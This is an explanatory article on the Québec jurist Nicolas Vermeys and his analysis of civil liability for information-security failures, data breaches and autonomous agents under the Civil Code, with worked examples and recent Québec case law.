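# Nicolas Vermeys on civil liability for information-security failures and autonomous systems

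## Vermeys's work and the Québec law it interprets

Nicolas Vermeys is a Canadian jurist who writes about civil liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, where the harm comes from a computer system. He examines whether a company that leaves a known security flaw unfixed must pay when a virus gets in and spreads to a stranger's machines, and who is liable when a machine that learns from experience does something nobody programmed. He considers both questions under the law of Québec, the only Canadian province whose private law rests on a civil code.

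### Career and writings

Vermeys is a law professor at the Université de Montréal, director of its public-law research centre (the Centre de recherche en droit public) and deputy director of the Cyberjustice Laboratory. *Cyberjustice et intelligence artificielle*, the syllabus of a June 2026 summer school, lists all three posts (Benyekhlef, 2026). Karim Benyekhlef founded the laboratory and has run it since 2010. Its researchers study how information technology can improve access to law and the courts. Vermeys's session at the summer school was a mock trial in mixed reality.

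IVADO's *Nicolas Vermeys*, a biographical page from a Montréal research consortium in artificial intelligence, describes him as a CISSP, a security professional certified by the international body (ISC)². Few jurists have this qualification. The training is relevant to his legal work because a dispute over a hacked network usually depends on what a careful system administrator would have done.

Vermeys's writing on liability began with a 2003 master's thesis on who can be made to compensate the victim of a computer virus when the culprit can't be found. The thesis became a book, *Virus informatiques: responsables et responsabilités*, in 2006. According to Visciano's review in *Les Cahiers de droit* (*Nicolas W. Vermeys, Virus informatiques*, 2008), Vermeys observed that the Criminal Code punishes only the intentional and malicious spreading of a virus, and that nobody in Canada had yet been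 charged with it. He therefore looked to civil law and to intermediaries, the people and firms who unintentionally pass a virus on and are far easier for a victim to identify than its author. He found no legal void there because, in his view, many ordinary rules apply to computers even though no separate "computer law" exists.

Visciano found the book inspiring but incomplete. She wanted a closer analysis of words such as "fault" and "negligence", some attention to European law, and more than a few pages on insurance. The point about insurance is her strongest criticism of a book on compensation, because a victim gains very little from a judgment against an intermediary with no money and no insurance.

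Vermeys then published an English article, *Computer "Insecurity" and Viral Attacks* (Vermeys, 2004), in *Lex Electronica*, the online law journal he had edited from 2001 to 2003. He asked what liability a business incurs when its badly secured system lets a virus reach other people, and how the business can limit that liability. The article grew out of a study he did for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

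His main work on the subject is the book *Responsabilité civile et sécurité informationnelle* (2010), on how much security the law requires of organisations that hold information. The Laboratoire de cyberjustice's *Publications Nicolas Vermeys* also lists a later chapter proposing an economic model for setting the limits of that obligation. In *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, Vermeys (2018) asked which liability regime suits autonomous systems. *A Legal Perspective on the Trials and Tribulations of AI* (2018), written with his American-based colleagues Giuffrida and Lederer, is a broader survey of how artificial intelligence and related technologies will affect the law. A 2020 book chapter discusses class actions by victims of a security failure and what those victims have to prove. A 2023 column discusses the notices organisations send to people about a breach.

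Vermeys's work on information security overlaps with his work on autonomous systems. When outsiders corrupt a learning system's behaviour by feeding it bad data, he treats the result as a failure of information security and refers readers to his 2010 book.

### A civil code and its commentators

A Québec judge deciding a claim for compensation starts from an article of the Civil Code, which the legislature adopted in 1991 and brought into force in 1994. In the other Canadian provinces, this area of law is common law, which judges have built up case by case. The Code's articles are short and very general. Vermeys remarks that the same articles, 1457 to 1481, govern a computer security flaw, faulty merchandise and a fistfight.

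Articles that general need interpretation. Courts provide some of it, and scholars provide much of the rest in treatises and scholarly articles, which Québec lawyers call *la doctrine*. Judges are not bound by this writing, but they find it persuasive and routinely cite it. The two groups also overlap. Jean-Louis Baudouin, who co-wrote the standard treatise on civil liability, *La responsabilité civile*, sat on the Québec Court of Appeal. Vermeys relies on that treatise for most of his basic propositions, including what a victim must prove.

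Legal scholarship matters more when there are few judgments. In 2004 no Québec court had yet heard a case about liability for a computer virus, and the only complete study Vermeys could name was his own thesis. He attributed the shortage to Québec's small population, which produces fewer lawsuits than those of France or the United States. Québec lawyers regularly borrow from outside the province, and Vermeys used American and English material where the common-law principle matches the civil-law one or leads to a similar result. His conclusions from that period are therefore predictions about what a judge would probably decide, and he called the exercise speculative.

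He has also set doctrine aside. Commentators had long held that, for the purposes of one article of the Code, a thing acts autonomously only if it moves. Vermeys replied that courts and authors had added this requirement, which is not in the text, and that authors who could not foresee artificial intelligence should not determine how the article applies to it. A court could likewise set aside his own proposals.

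### Article 1457: duty, reason and proof

Article 1457 sets out the general rule of extracontractual liability (tort, in common-law terms), the duty to compensate someone for harm where no contract governs the matter. Every person must follow the rules of conduct that circumstances, usage or law impose, so as not to injure others. Anyone who fails in this duty must compensate for the resulting injury, whether bodily, material or moral (such as humiliation or distress). In certain cases, a person must also compensate for harm caused by someone else or by things in their custody.

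Only someone "endowed with reason" is liable for breaching the duty, so a toddler who unplugs a hospital server commits no fault in the legal sense. Vermeys relies heavily on this phrase, which he reads as making reason, not intelligence, the foundation of liability. He notes that the Code refers to a reasonable person in several places but never to an intelligent one. He uses this distinction to answer those who think a sufficiently intelligent machine could itself be liable.

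To support the distinction between intelligence and reason, Vermeys cites *R. c. Boisvert* (2011) as showing that courts may regard a person with autism or a similar condition as intelligent but not endowed with reason. The judgment is weaker support than the wording of the Code because *Boisvert* was a criminal prosecution. Vermeys himself noted in 2004, when discussing a Supreme Court ruling on whether information is a "thing", that a word need not mean the same in criminal and civil law.

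A victim who sues under article 1457 must prove fault, injury and a causal link between them.

Fault is a failure to act as a reasonably prudent and diligent person would have in the same circumstances. It is easiest to prove when the defendant broke a specific legal rule. When Vermeys wrote in 2004, no statute prohibited security flaws as such, so a victim had to rely on the general duty and compare the defendant with a careful person in the same line of work. Fault may be deliberate, but in computer cases it is usually negligence, meaning that somebody failed to take a precaution they should have taken. Injury is the loss itself, such as the cost of repairing a system or the income lost while it is down. The causal link requires the fault to be the direct cause of the injury.

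The SQL Slammer worm, with which Vermeys opens his article, illustrates what a plaintiff would have to prove. The worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, briefly shut down private networks in Asia, Europe and the Americas in January 2003, disrupting flights and cash machines. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software that had been public for six months and for which Microsoft offered a free patch. Suppose that a bookshop lost a day's sales because the worm reached it from the server of a company it had never dealt with, and that the company had not installed the patch. The fault looks easy to prove because the patch was free and well known, and so does the injury, from the shop's accounts. The causal link is harder to prove because the shop must show that the worm came from that server, when thousands of others were sending out identical copies.

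If any of the three is missing, the claim fails. Vermeys gives the example of a business with no security policy. Proving the lack of a policy doesn't help a victim unless a prudent business would have had one and its absence at least contributed to the damage.

Article 1463 makes an employer liable for faults that its employees commit in the course of their work, so the victim can sue the company without working out which employee forgot to install the patch. This is why Vermeys treats the administrator and the company as one defendant. Article 1465 covers harm caused by the autonomous act of a thing. The thing's custodian, meaning the person with the power to supervise, direct and control it, must repair that harm unless they prove that they committed no fault, so the victim doesn't have to prove fault.

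### With a contract and without one

If the worm had reached the bookshop from the firm it pays to host its website, the claim would be contractual, and article 1458 would apply instead of article 1457. The issue would be whether the firm had kept its promises to the shop. Article 1458 would prevent the shop from choosing the extracontractual rules because they suited it better.

The difference matters most to a business that wants to cap its losses. The Code lets contracting parties limit liability for material injury, and Vermeys advises businesses to include such a clause in every contract they sign. The clause has no effect on bodily or moral injury. Under article 1474, it also doesn't protect a party whose fault was intentional or gross, which is a serious restriction for a firm that has ignored warnings for months.

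A business has much less protection against claims by third parties. It cannot escape liability to them by posting a notice, although the notice may count as a warning of danger. The status of website disclaimers is less clear, and in 2004 Vermeys found no Québec decision on whether a disclaimer on a web page is a contract term or a mere notice. Even if visiting a site creates a contract, the owner must prove that the visitor knew of the disclaimer at the time, so a disclaimer hidden on a back page should not bind anybody. If the disclaimer is only a notice, a visitor who read it and continued anyway may have to bear part of the loss for imprudence.

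### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide the protection of information into three properties. An organisation's duty to protect the information it holds, called the information security obligation, covers all three.

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can see the information. It fails when a clinic emails a list of patients and their diagnoses to the wrong address.
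- **Integrity** means that the information stays complete and unaltered except where someone with authority changes it. It fails when a software error turns a dose of 5 milligrams into 50 in a pharmacy's records.
- **Availability** means that authorised people can get at the information when they need it. It fails when a bank's cash machines stop working, as some did during the Slammer attack.

Vermeys quotes two American authors, Cheryl Massingale and Faye Borthick, who make the same division in ordinary words when they write that information on an unprotected system is likely to be "stolen, altered, or lost". He also finds two of the properties in Québec's 2001 Act to establish a legal framework for information technology. Section 19 concerns the integrity of documents, and section 25 requires whoever controls access to a confidential document to take appropriate measures to protect it.

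The division matters in a lawsuit because the type of injury tends to depend on which property failed. A bank customer without cash has a material loss that he can calculate. The pharmacy's patient may suffer bodily harm. The people on the clinic's list may have lost no money, and must then persuade a court that their distress is an injury the law compensates.

### What Vermeys means by an autonomous agent

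Vermeys considers "artificial intelligence" too loose a term to help decide liability. People apply it to video game characters, voice assistants such as Siri and driverless cars, which have little in common when something goes wrong. He instead uses the term "autonomous agent", which he defines, adapting a definition from Québec's French-language office, as a system that determines its own actions and internal state without a third party intervening. He avoids "robot" because the word brings science fiction to mind. He treats autonomous agents as a subset of intelligent agents, many of which cannot act without outside intervention.

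Vermeys excludes most "smart" devices from his inquiry, such as the robot vacuum cleaner. Although it runs on a battery, works alone and has sensors to detect obstacles, in his view it raises no new legal or philosophical question, because it is a thing in the ordinary sense and the Code already has rules for things. A court would reason about it much as it would about a lawnmower. A guest who trips over it can seek compensation from its custodian, or from the manufacturer if the machine has a safety defect, meaning that it does not offer the safety a person is normally entitled to expect.

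The example shows a weakness in the definition, because a vacuum cleaner that crosses a room by itself also acts without the intervention of a third party, at least in everyday language. The systems that worry Vermeys differ from it because they learn. He singles out tools that use deep learning, in which layers of artificial neurons adjust themselves to large amounts of data, and he quotes the French jurist Nathalie Nevejans on how much harder it may be to trace the origin of damage once a machine can teach itself new things. The difference is therefore one of degree, even between products of the same kind. A vacuum cleaner that learns from experience which objects to avoid is somewhat closer to an autonomous agent than an older model that looks exactly the same.

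## How much security the law requires

Québec's statutes on information security call for "reasonable", "adequate" or "sufficient" measures, usually without naming products or procedures. Each organisation must decide what that means for its own servers, staff and files. Thomson Reuters, the publisher of Vermeys's 2010 book, describes this as the difficulty he wanted to resolve. A business can choose among many technical solutions but will find few judgments showing which one a court would accept.

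Legislatures have a reason to draft this way. In *LCCJTI+*, a report to Québec's Ministry of Justice on updating the 2001 information technology statute, Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys (2023) warn that a legislature that ties a rule to one mechanism is assuming the mechanism will still be useful years later. The statute contains detailed rules on digital certificates, which in 2001 seemed almost the only way to prove identity online, but by 2023 no court had dealt with those rules.

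### Security as a duty to reduce risk

In the 2010 book, Vermeys redefines the information security obligation as a duty to reduce the risks that threaten information. Legal dictionaries describe security as the state of someone sheltered from risk. Nobody can remove every risk, so an organisation becomes more secure by controlling its risks as far as it can. It must analyse its risks because it cannot control those it has not identified. Gautrais and colleagues restate this reasoning, crediting the book, and observe that legislators have since moved in the same direction. Canada, the United States and Mexico recognise in their trade agreement that a risk-based approach to cybersecurity may work better than prescriptive rules.

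A risk analysis usually starts with an inventory. A dental clinic might list its patient records, appointment book and payroll, then consider what could happen to each. A thief could take a laptop, a virus could lock the records, or a burst pipe could destroy the server. The clinic estimates how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, then decides how to respond. It might encrypt the laptop and keep a copy of the records in another building, but accept the small risk that a visitor reads the appointment book over the receptionist's shoulder. If a patient later sued, a judge could examine whether the estimates were sensible when made and whether the clinic did what it had decided to do.

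The analysis has to cover more than secrecy. Gautrais and colleagues quote a joke by John Viega and Gary McGraw, two writers on software security, that the most secure computer is one with a wiped disk and no power, buried in concrete. That computer would be safe from theft but useless. Extra locks on a patient's file make a leak less likely but make it more likely that the dentist can't open the file in time. The report also cites René Vergé, who considers an organisation negligent if it loses essential data in a fire because it kept no backup, even though no outsider saw the data.

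Québec lawyers distinguish three levels of intensity for a legal duty. Under an obligation of means, a person must take reasonable care, and the victim has to prove that they didn't. Under an obligation of result, a person who fails to achieve the result is liable unless an unforeseeable and irresistible event caused the failure. Under an obligation of guarantee, even such an event is no excuse. Thomson Reuters describes the book's purpose as establishing the level of security that a reasonably prudent and diligent business must adopt, which is the language of an obligation of means. That reading suits a duty to reduce risk, since a company can reduce its risks competently and still suffer a break-in. It also means that a break-in does not by itself prove fault.

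In his 2004 article Vermeys compared the defendant with a reasonable system administrator, but in the book he uses a reasonably prudent and diligent head of information security. The change probably widens the inquiry, because an administrator installs software while a head of security is also responsible for budgets, training and procedures. Vermeys had already pointed that way in 2004, when he quoted Massingale and Borthick's list of ways a systems manager can breach the duty of care, which includes failing to train and supervise employees as well as failing to find, correct or warn of defects.

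### The duties in Québec's statutes

The 2001 information technology statute has security rules in several sections. Section 19 requires anyone who must keep a document to preserve its integrity and to keep available the equipment needed to read it. A company that archives its contracts on magnetic tape and then throws away its last tape drive would break this rule even if every tape were intact. Section 25 mentions access controls as one suitable measure for protecting confidential documents.

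Section 26, whose text appears in the slide presentation *Encadrement juridique de la cybersécurité*, divides duties between a customer and the firm that stores its documents. The customer must tell the provider beforehand how much confidentiality the documents need and who may see them. The provider must then make sure that the agreed technical means are in place. An accounting firm that sends its clients' tax files to a hosting company without saying they are confidential has therefore failed in its own duty. If it did say so, and the host agreed to encrypt the files but never did, the host's breach is easy to prove because the agreement sets the standard the host had to meet.

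Gautrais and colleagues find both sections badly drafted. Section 25 deals only with confidentiality. Section 26 requires providers to ensure security and also to protect integrity and confidentiality, which is redundant because both are components of security. It doesn't mention availability, so they infer a duty to ensure it from the provider's duty to keep unauthorised people out, which presumably implies letting authorised people in. They would rather have the legislature state this duty than leave it to the courts, and they propose rewriting both sections to give confidentiality, integrity and availability equal weight.

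For personal information, the main rule for businesses is section 10 of the private-sector privacy statute. A business must take the security measures necessary to protect the information, and those measures must be reasonable given its sensitivity, purpose, quantity, distribution and storage medium. The section lists these factors but doesn't specify any technology. A clinic's diagnoses need more protection than a florist's delivery list, and a million records need more than fifty. Under section 93.1, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an organisation that infringes a right under the statute intentionally or through gross negligence, and causes harm, may owe punitive damages of at least $1,000. Public bodies come under a separate access and privacy statute, which according to Gautrais and colleagues has indirectly required them to analyse security risks since a 2021 reform.

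The 2023 report raises concerns about leaving security to privacy law. The security article of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation covers only personal data, so a company's trade secrets don't get the same protection. Québec's 2001 statute has a wider reach because it refers to confidential information in general. The report recommends against following the international trend towards separate security rules for each sector, function or technology, because they are likely to miss some present or future risks.

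### Five questions for a court

None of these texts tells a judge how to decide whether a particular company did enough. In 2004 Vermeys predicted that a judge would ask five questions, which he took from a 1987 article by the American author John Jay Fossett:

1. Is a suitable technology generally available?
2. Can the defendant reasonably afford it?
3. Does the industry make at least limited use of it for the purpose in question?
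4. Is the precaution so imperative that safety demands this technology?
5. Was its absence a direct cause of the injury?

The first three questions are easy to answer for the SQL Slammer worm, since the patch was free and many administrators had installed it. The fourth requires more judgment, but a database server open to the internet with a known vulnerability is a strong candidate. The fifth depends on tracing the worm back to the defendant's machine.

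Vermeys thought that positive answers would most probably amount to an admission of fault. But the fifth question concerns causation, which a plaintiff must prove separately from fault. A company that ignores a free and essential patch is careless even if no one is harmed. It makes more sense to treat only the first four questions as a test of fault.

Whether a defendant can afford a precaution doesn't determine whether the precaution is worth taking. A large bank could pay for a measure that prevents almost nothing, while a struggling shop might be unable to pay for one that would spare its customers large losses. If the law excused the shop because it couldn't pay, its customers would bear those losses.

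### Industry custom

Vermeys treats industry custom as relevant to whether a business's security was reasonable, but not as decisive. Businesses accused of poor security often reply that their competitors do the same. If 90% of administrators use a given technology or something better, a defendant who uses it can argue that it took reasonable means. But if custom were decisive, no business would have a legal reason to improve on its competitors. Vermeys adds that industries write their own norms, and that consumers, who suffer when those norms are too low, seldom have a say in them.

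Vermeys relies on two decisions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case about tugboats without working radios to receive storm warnings, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt precautions. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". In *Roberge v. Bolduc* (1991), a case about a notary, Justice L'Heureux-Dubé wrote for the Supreme Court of Canada that following the practice of one's peers may be strong evidence of reasonable conduct but is not conclusive, and that a professional who follows an unreasonable practice can be liable. *Roberge* matters more in Québec because it is a civil-law decision of the country's highest court.

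Technical standards raise much the same issue. The best known is ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Gautrais and colleagues accept that courts and legislators must take standards into account, but describe them as numerous, often vague, expensive and shaped by the interests of particular players. They also say that a separate ISO standard for cloud services adds little to the general one. They advise the government against giving standards a dominant place, because that would hand part of its authority to private bodies. A certificate of compliance would then be, like custom under *Roberge*, useful evidence that a plaintiff can rebut.

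### What a precaution is worth

To decide which technology a business can reasonably be expected to use, Vermeys turned to a formula that Judge Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Canadian courts have also used it. With *B* for the cost of the precaution, *P* for the probability of the loss and *L* for its size, a failure to take the precaution is negligent when

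*B* < *P* × *L*

Vermeys gives the example of a $100 loss that occurs nine times out of ten. The expected loss is $100 × 0.9 = $90, so he concludes that a business is negligent if it refuses a measure costing less than $90, but no court could expect it to spend $500.

The example works only if the measure removes the risk completely, and security measures seldom do. Suppose that a $60 filter reduces the probability of the loss from 0.9 to 0.4. The expected loss falls from $90 to $40, so the business would spend $60 to save $50. Under Vermeys's rule it would still be negligent not to buy the filter, because $60 is less than $90. The correct comparison is between the cost of the measure and the loss it avoids:

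*B* < (*P* before − *P* after) × *L*

| Measure | Cost | Probability of loss afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Vermeys's 2004 rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | $60 | 0.4 | $50 | Required | Not required |
| Strong filter | $60 | 0.1 | $80 | Required | Required |
| Complete replacement | $500 | 0 | $90 | Not required | Not required |

Some measures reduce the damage from an incident without making it less likely. If a virus has a 90% chance of causing $100 in damage, a backup that halves the damage cuts the expected loss from $90 to $45, so it is worth having if it costs less than $45. A court should compare the expected loss with and without the precaution. The correction makes no difference for a free, harmless patch, which any reduction in risk justifies, but it matters for expensive measures with partial effects, such as monitoring services and staff training.

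According to the Laboratoire de cyberjustice, Vermeys's later chapter on an economic model appeared in a volume of essays in honour of Ejan Mackaay. Vermeys had cited Mackaay's work on the economic analysis of law for the Hand formula in 2004. Any such economic model must use the corrected comparison to avoid requiring measures that cost more than they save.

A company that analyses its own risks will naturally think of its own downtime and repairs, but *L* must also include what customers and strangers stand to lose, because the general duty of care exists to protect other people. Vermeys quotes the American writer Christopher McGuire, who observes that once a company has secured its computer against use in an attack on one other machine, protecting a further 100 million machines costs almost nothing extra. The potential harm grows with the network while the cost of preventing it hardly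 changes, so it is very hard to justify omitting basic precautions.

### Patches and the comparison with doctors

Vermeys first concludes that because patches are normally free, the Hand formula leaves no legal justification for ignoring one. He then adds that a patch can slow a system down, interfere with other programs or open a more dangerous vulnerability than the one it fixes, and these risks also count as costs. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10,000, and the patch has a 2% chance of crashing a booking system at a cost of $50,000. The expected cost of installing the patch is $1,000, so a careful administrator installs it. If the chance of a crash were 30%, the expected cost would be $15,000, and the administrator would do better to test the patch first and protect the server some other way in the meantime.

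What the administrator knew or should have known also matters. Vermeys doesn't expect anyone to read every study and white paper. It is negligent not to know about a flaw that is almost common knowledge in the field, but a court would be much less likely to find negligence if an administrator missed an obscure and recent warning.

Vermeys uses a medical analogy to explain how quickly updates must be installed. In *Bérard-Guillette v. Maheux*, a Québec court held that a doctor was not liable for failing to offer a treatment that was still experimental. The court compared the doctor with good doctors of the period, not with an ideal one. By analogy, administrators need not install every patch the moment it appears, but they must follow developments and keep their systems in line with industry standards. This is compatible with *Roberge* only if "good doctors" means competent ones and not merely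 typical ones, because otherwise the analogy would bring back custom as a defence.

Vermeys says the comparison is imperfect because computer technology changes faster than medicine, so administrators may have to react more quickly than doctors. The two worms he mentions show how much the available time can vary. Slammer struck six months after the flaw was discovered. Blaster, in August 2003, exploited a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch only in mid-July. An administrator who spent four weeks testing each patch would have been safe from Slammer but might have been hit by Blaster. The comparison is also imperfect because a patch the manufacturer has tested and released to all its customers is closer to an approved drug than to an experimental one. *Bérard-Guillette* therefore supports a short delay for testing better than it supports waiting to see whether other companies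 install the patch.

### Audits and security policies

A business can also pay an outsider to look for flaws. Vermeys argues that a flaw a professional auditor failed to find was probably not foreseeable, and that a judge would most likely not hold the company liable for it. But if the auditor was careless and counts as the company's agent, the company is liable to the victim for the auditor's fault under article 1463, although it can recover the money from the auditor. An independent firm that takes no direction from its client is less clearly an agent, so this risk depends on how the parties organised the work. A more practical danger is that a company commissions an audit and ignores the results, because the report would then prove that it knew about the flaw.

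Vermeys thinks a written security policy also helps, because a judge will be more inclined to favour a defendant who takes security seriously, but much depends on what the policy covers and how the business applies it. A policy that requires monthly updates will hurt a company that last updated its servers two years ago, because the plaintiff can cite the policy as evidence of what the company itself considered prudent.

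### Recent decisions

Québec courts now hear claims about inadequate security, though few have reached a full trial. In *Abalain c. Fédération des Caisses Desjardins du Québec* (2025), a small-claims case in the Cour du Québec, a member of the Desjardins financial group sought $15,000 over the massive theft of its customers' data in 2019. The judge dismissed the claim because the member had offered no evidence of the harm she alleged or of a fault in how Desjardins protected her information. The ruling has little weight as a precedent, but requiring proof of fault is consistent with an obligation of means.

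A plaintiff has less to prove when asking permission to bring a class action. The law firm Osler's review of privacy cases, *Revue de la jurisprudence sur la protection de la vie privée* (2025), discusses *Royer c. Capital One*, which arose after a former employee gained access to credit card applications from about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians. The first judge found sufficient evidence of contractual fault, partly because the bank had not adequately protected the data and had taken too long to discover the leak. The judge was only screening the case, so this was not a finding of negligence.

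The fullest recent example is the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Groupe Tyt inc. c. Caisse Desjardins de Drummondville* (2026), decided after a trial with expert witnesses on security measures. In June 2020, fraudsters posing as the president of a trucking company persuaded its chief accountant to send US$1.75 million to Hong Kong and China in five transfers. Desjardins's detection algorithm blocked the first two. An analyst then telephoned the accountant, who was following the fraudsters' instructions and falsely said that the money was for a new supplier whose goods had arrived. Desjardins released the funds. It did not check the third and fourth transfers because the recipient was the same as for the second. The trucking company never recovered about US$1.06 million.

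The Cour supérieure du Québec held Desjardins partly liable, mainly because of the analyst's intervention. It found gaps in her training and no procedure for ruling out the signs of fraud, and concluded that these had created a "residual risk" that Desjardins had to bear. The trucking company had also contributed to its own loss, so the court awarded it only limited amounts. The decision supports Vermeys's broader view of what security involves, because Desjardins had suitable technology and the court faulted how it had prepared its staff to respond to the alerts. It doesn't directly confirm his predictions about viruses, since the dispute was contractual and concerned deceived employees, not stolen data or an unpatched server.

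## Proving the harm and tracing its cause

A victim who has shown that a company's security was unreasonable must still prove an injury and trace it to that company's fault. In *Lamoureux v. IIROC* (2022), a class action over a lost laptop, the defendant admitted its fault but still won in the Quebec Court of Appeal on these two points.

### Lost data as an injury

In his 2004 article, Vermeys counted lost data as damage, alongside repair costs and lost income, but saw a possible objection because data is not tangible. Some American judges had reasoned that a virus that erases files usually leaves the disk in working order, so the owner's property is undamaged. As the writer Clive Gringras described it, a disk stores files as patterns of magnetic particles, and a virus only changes which way the particles point.

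Vermeys doubted that Québec courts would agree, because later American decisions had abandoned the reasoning and Québec's 2001 information technology statute went against it. Article 1457 gives him another argument, since it requires an injury to a person and doesn't mention damage to an object. For example, a photographer who has to refund a couple after losing their wedding pictures loses money even if the disk still works.

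Harm is harder to prove when data is copied. After a thief copies a customer's card number, the customer still has the number, the card and, for the moment, all of the money. Most of the recent Québec litigation is about whether that customer has suffered a harm the law compensates.

### Two infected sources

Vermeys explains causation with an example in which two people shoot a third almost simultaneously, and either bullet could have killed the victim. The second bullet hit someone who was already dead and so caused no injury, but nobody can prove who fired it. Under the ordinary rules, neither shooter would be liable. The same problem arises when two copies of one virus reach a computer from two different companies.

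Article 1480 of the Civil Code solves this problem. It applies where several people have committed separate faults, each of which may have caused the injury, and it is impossible to determine which one did. Those people are then solidarily liable, meaning the victim can make any one of them pay the whole amount. If the virus cost a bookshop $8,000, the shop can collect $8,000 from either company. It has to prove that both were at fault and that either could have infected it, but not which one did.

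Article 1480 is less useful when there are many possible sources. The phrase "which of them actually caused it" seems to imply that one of the careless parties did. If a third copy of the virus came from a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, the bookshop's loss might be nobody's fault, and it is uncertain whether a court would still apply the article to the two careless senders. The SQL Slammer worm, with its thousands of senders, is an extreme case of this difficulty.

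### Carelessness that lets someone else do the damage

Most companies that pass on a virus are themselves victims of whoever sent it to them. Vermeys compares them to a gun owner who leaves the weapon unattended, so that somebody else picks it up and fires. He gives three criteria for holding the careless person liable as well:

1. The careless act made the injury objectively possible.
2. The injury was reasonably predictable.
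3. The act's time and place put it logically within the chain of events.

An administrator who left the Slammer flaw unpatched for six months easily meets the first two conditions. The third is easy to meet if the company's server infected the bookshop directly, but much harder if the worm passed through twenty other networks over several weeks.

Vermeys treats these criteria as part of article 1480, but that reading is doubtful because the article deals with uncertainty about which fault caused the injury. In the gun example, everyone knows what happened, and both faults contributed. The criteria fit better as a test of the causal link that article 1457 already requires.

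Vermeys also worried about how far liability would extend. He quoted a common-law formula under which a system manager owes a duty only to "foreseeable plaintiffs", but noted that on the internet this could mean almost anyone, making a company's liability practically infinite. The third criterion might stop a victim from reaching too far back along the chain, but he suspected that courts would give it less weight when the fault was obvious. The Quebec Court of Appeal's later decision in *Royer c. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* (2025) weakens the common-law part of this analysis. The judges warned against importing common-law reasoning into Québec civil liability, using the example of a Supreme Court ruling that denied compensation because the harm was not reasonably foreseeable. They wrote that Québec law would have approached the question differently, even if it might have reached the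 same result.

### One fraud and dozens of possible leaks

A leak of personal data raises a different causation problem from a virus. In *Réflexion sur l'effectivité de l'obligation de divulgation d'incidents de sécurité* (2023), Vermeys points out that dozens, if not hundreds, of businesses hold the same information about each Quebecer, and several may have a breach in the same period. Someone who discovers a loan in their name can seldom show whose leak the fraudster used unless a company is completely open about what happened.

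Article 1480 could in theory help, since each leak may have caused the fraud. But the victim would have to identify the companies, prove a separate fault by each, and deal with the possibility that the fraudster got the data some other way, for instance by tricking the victim with a fake email.

Vermeys credits the causation point to his earlier chapter "Why Class Action Suits for Security Breaches Need to Look Beyond Privacy Concerns", whose title states its thesis, published in Cofone's *Class Actions in Privacy Law* (2021). In 2023 he also cited the chapter for the observation that most breach-notification statutes deal only with confidentiality, not integrity or availability, and ignore sensitive information that isn't personal, such as trade secrets. For example, a manufacturer that can't open its order book for a week because of a security failure has no privacy claim.

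There is also a practical argument for his thesis. When a service goes down, customers know whose service failed and when, and they can often calculate their losses. They therefore avoid the two problems that most trouble victims of a leak, proving the harm and tracing its cause.

### The lost laptop

*Lamoureux* shows how serious those problems are. According to the Quebec Superior Court's trial judgment, *Danny Lamoureux c. OCRCVM* (2021), an inspector for the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), which supervised investment dealers, left his laptop on the baggage rack of a train in February 2013. The laptop, which was never found, held personal information about more than 50,000 investors. It had a password, but IIROC had not encrypted the data despite internal policies meant to provide greater security.

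A first class action failed in 2014 because the plaintiff had not shown any compensable harm. Danny Lamoureux then brought a second one with more detailed allegations, and the case went to an eight-day trial. The judge dismissed the action, and the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld her decision in May 2022.

| Loss claimed | Trial judge's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Anxiety, anger and stress | Below the threshold for compensation |
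| Monitoring one's own accounts | No more than people normally do |
| Time spent dealing with credit agencies | Possibly compensable, but not here, where IIROC provided the services free |
| Shame and delays in obtaining credit | Not compensable on the evidence; the delays came from a free fraud alert that investors could have refused |
| Fraud and identity theft | No proven link with the lost computer |

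The appeal judges had no doubt that investors who were victims of fraud or identity theft had suffered damage, including lost time and anxiety. The claim failed because Lamoureux had not proved, on a balance of probabilities, that the laptop was the source of the fraud or identity theft. IIROC's expert testified that a leak from the laptop would have led to many more credit applications, more suspected fraud, online discussion of the incident and greater similarity between the frauds. Lamoureux offered no contrary evidence.

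A small increase in fraud after a leak can leave all of its victims without compensation, because none of them can show that the leak probably caused their own loss. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of 50,000 investors, or 500 people, would have suffered fraud anyway, and that 600 actually did. The laptop probably caused about 100 frauds, but the chance that it caused any particular victim's loss is only 100 in 600, or 17%, so no individual could meet the balance of probabilities. With 1,100 frauds, the chance would be 600 in 1,100, or 55%, and every victim could argue that the laptop was the more likely cause.

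The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal, but *Lamoureux* still leaves open the possibility that worry over a leak can be an injury. The appeal judges found no obvious error in the trial judge's reading of the evidence, and another plaintiff might bring better evidence.

### What injury the courts will consider

*Royer*, the class action over the stolen Capital One credit card applications, raised the question at an earlier stage. The first judge had allowed the case to proceed only for the cost of credit monitoring beyond the two free years the bank had offered. The plaintiff, Michael Royer, had not paid for any such monitoring himself. In February 2025 the Quebec Court of Appeal replaced this limit with a general question about whether the defendants owed compensatory damages, and how much.

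Vermeys distinguishes a violation of privacy from its consequences. The violation alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. Whether its consequences are compensable depends on the type and amount of information leaked and what happens to it afterwards. A leaked date of birth will very probably have no compensable consequences, while a leaked medical condition may well have some.

The judges then distinguished possible future identity theft, which is too speculative to compensate, from a present danger to a person's financial security, which the parties had conflated with it. That danger exists if sensitive information is already available to wrongdoers, and both the cost of responding to it and the distress may go beyond ordinary inconvenience. Whether such a danger existed was a matter for trial. The judges distinguished the case from that of the lost laptop because the Capital One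 thief had deliberately sought the data and somebody had posted details of the security flaw on a code-sharing website.

On March 19, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the applications for leave to appeal in *Michael Royer, et al. v. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)*, so the lower court's ruling stands. That ruling is compatible with *Lamoureux* because a plaintiff seeking authorization, the court's permission to bring a class action, needs only an arguable case, while Lamoureux had to prove his at trial.

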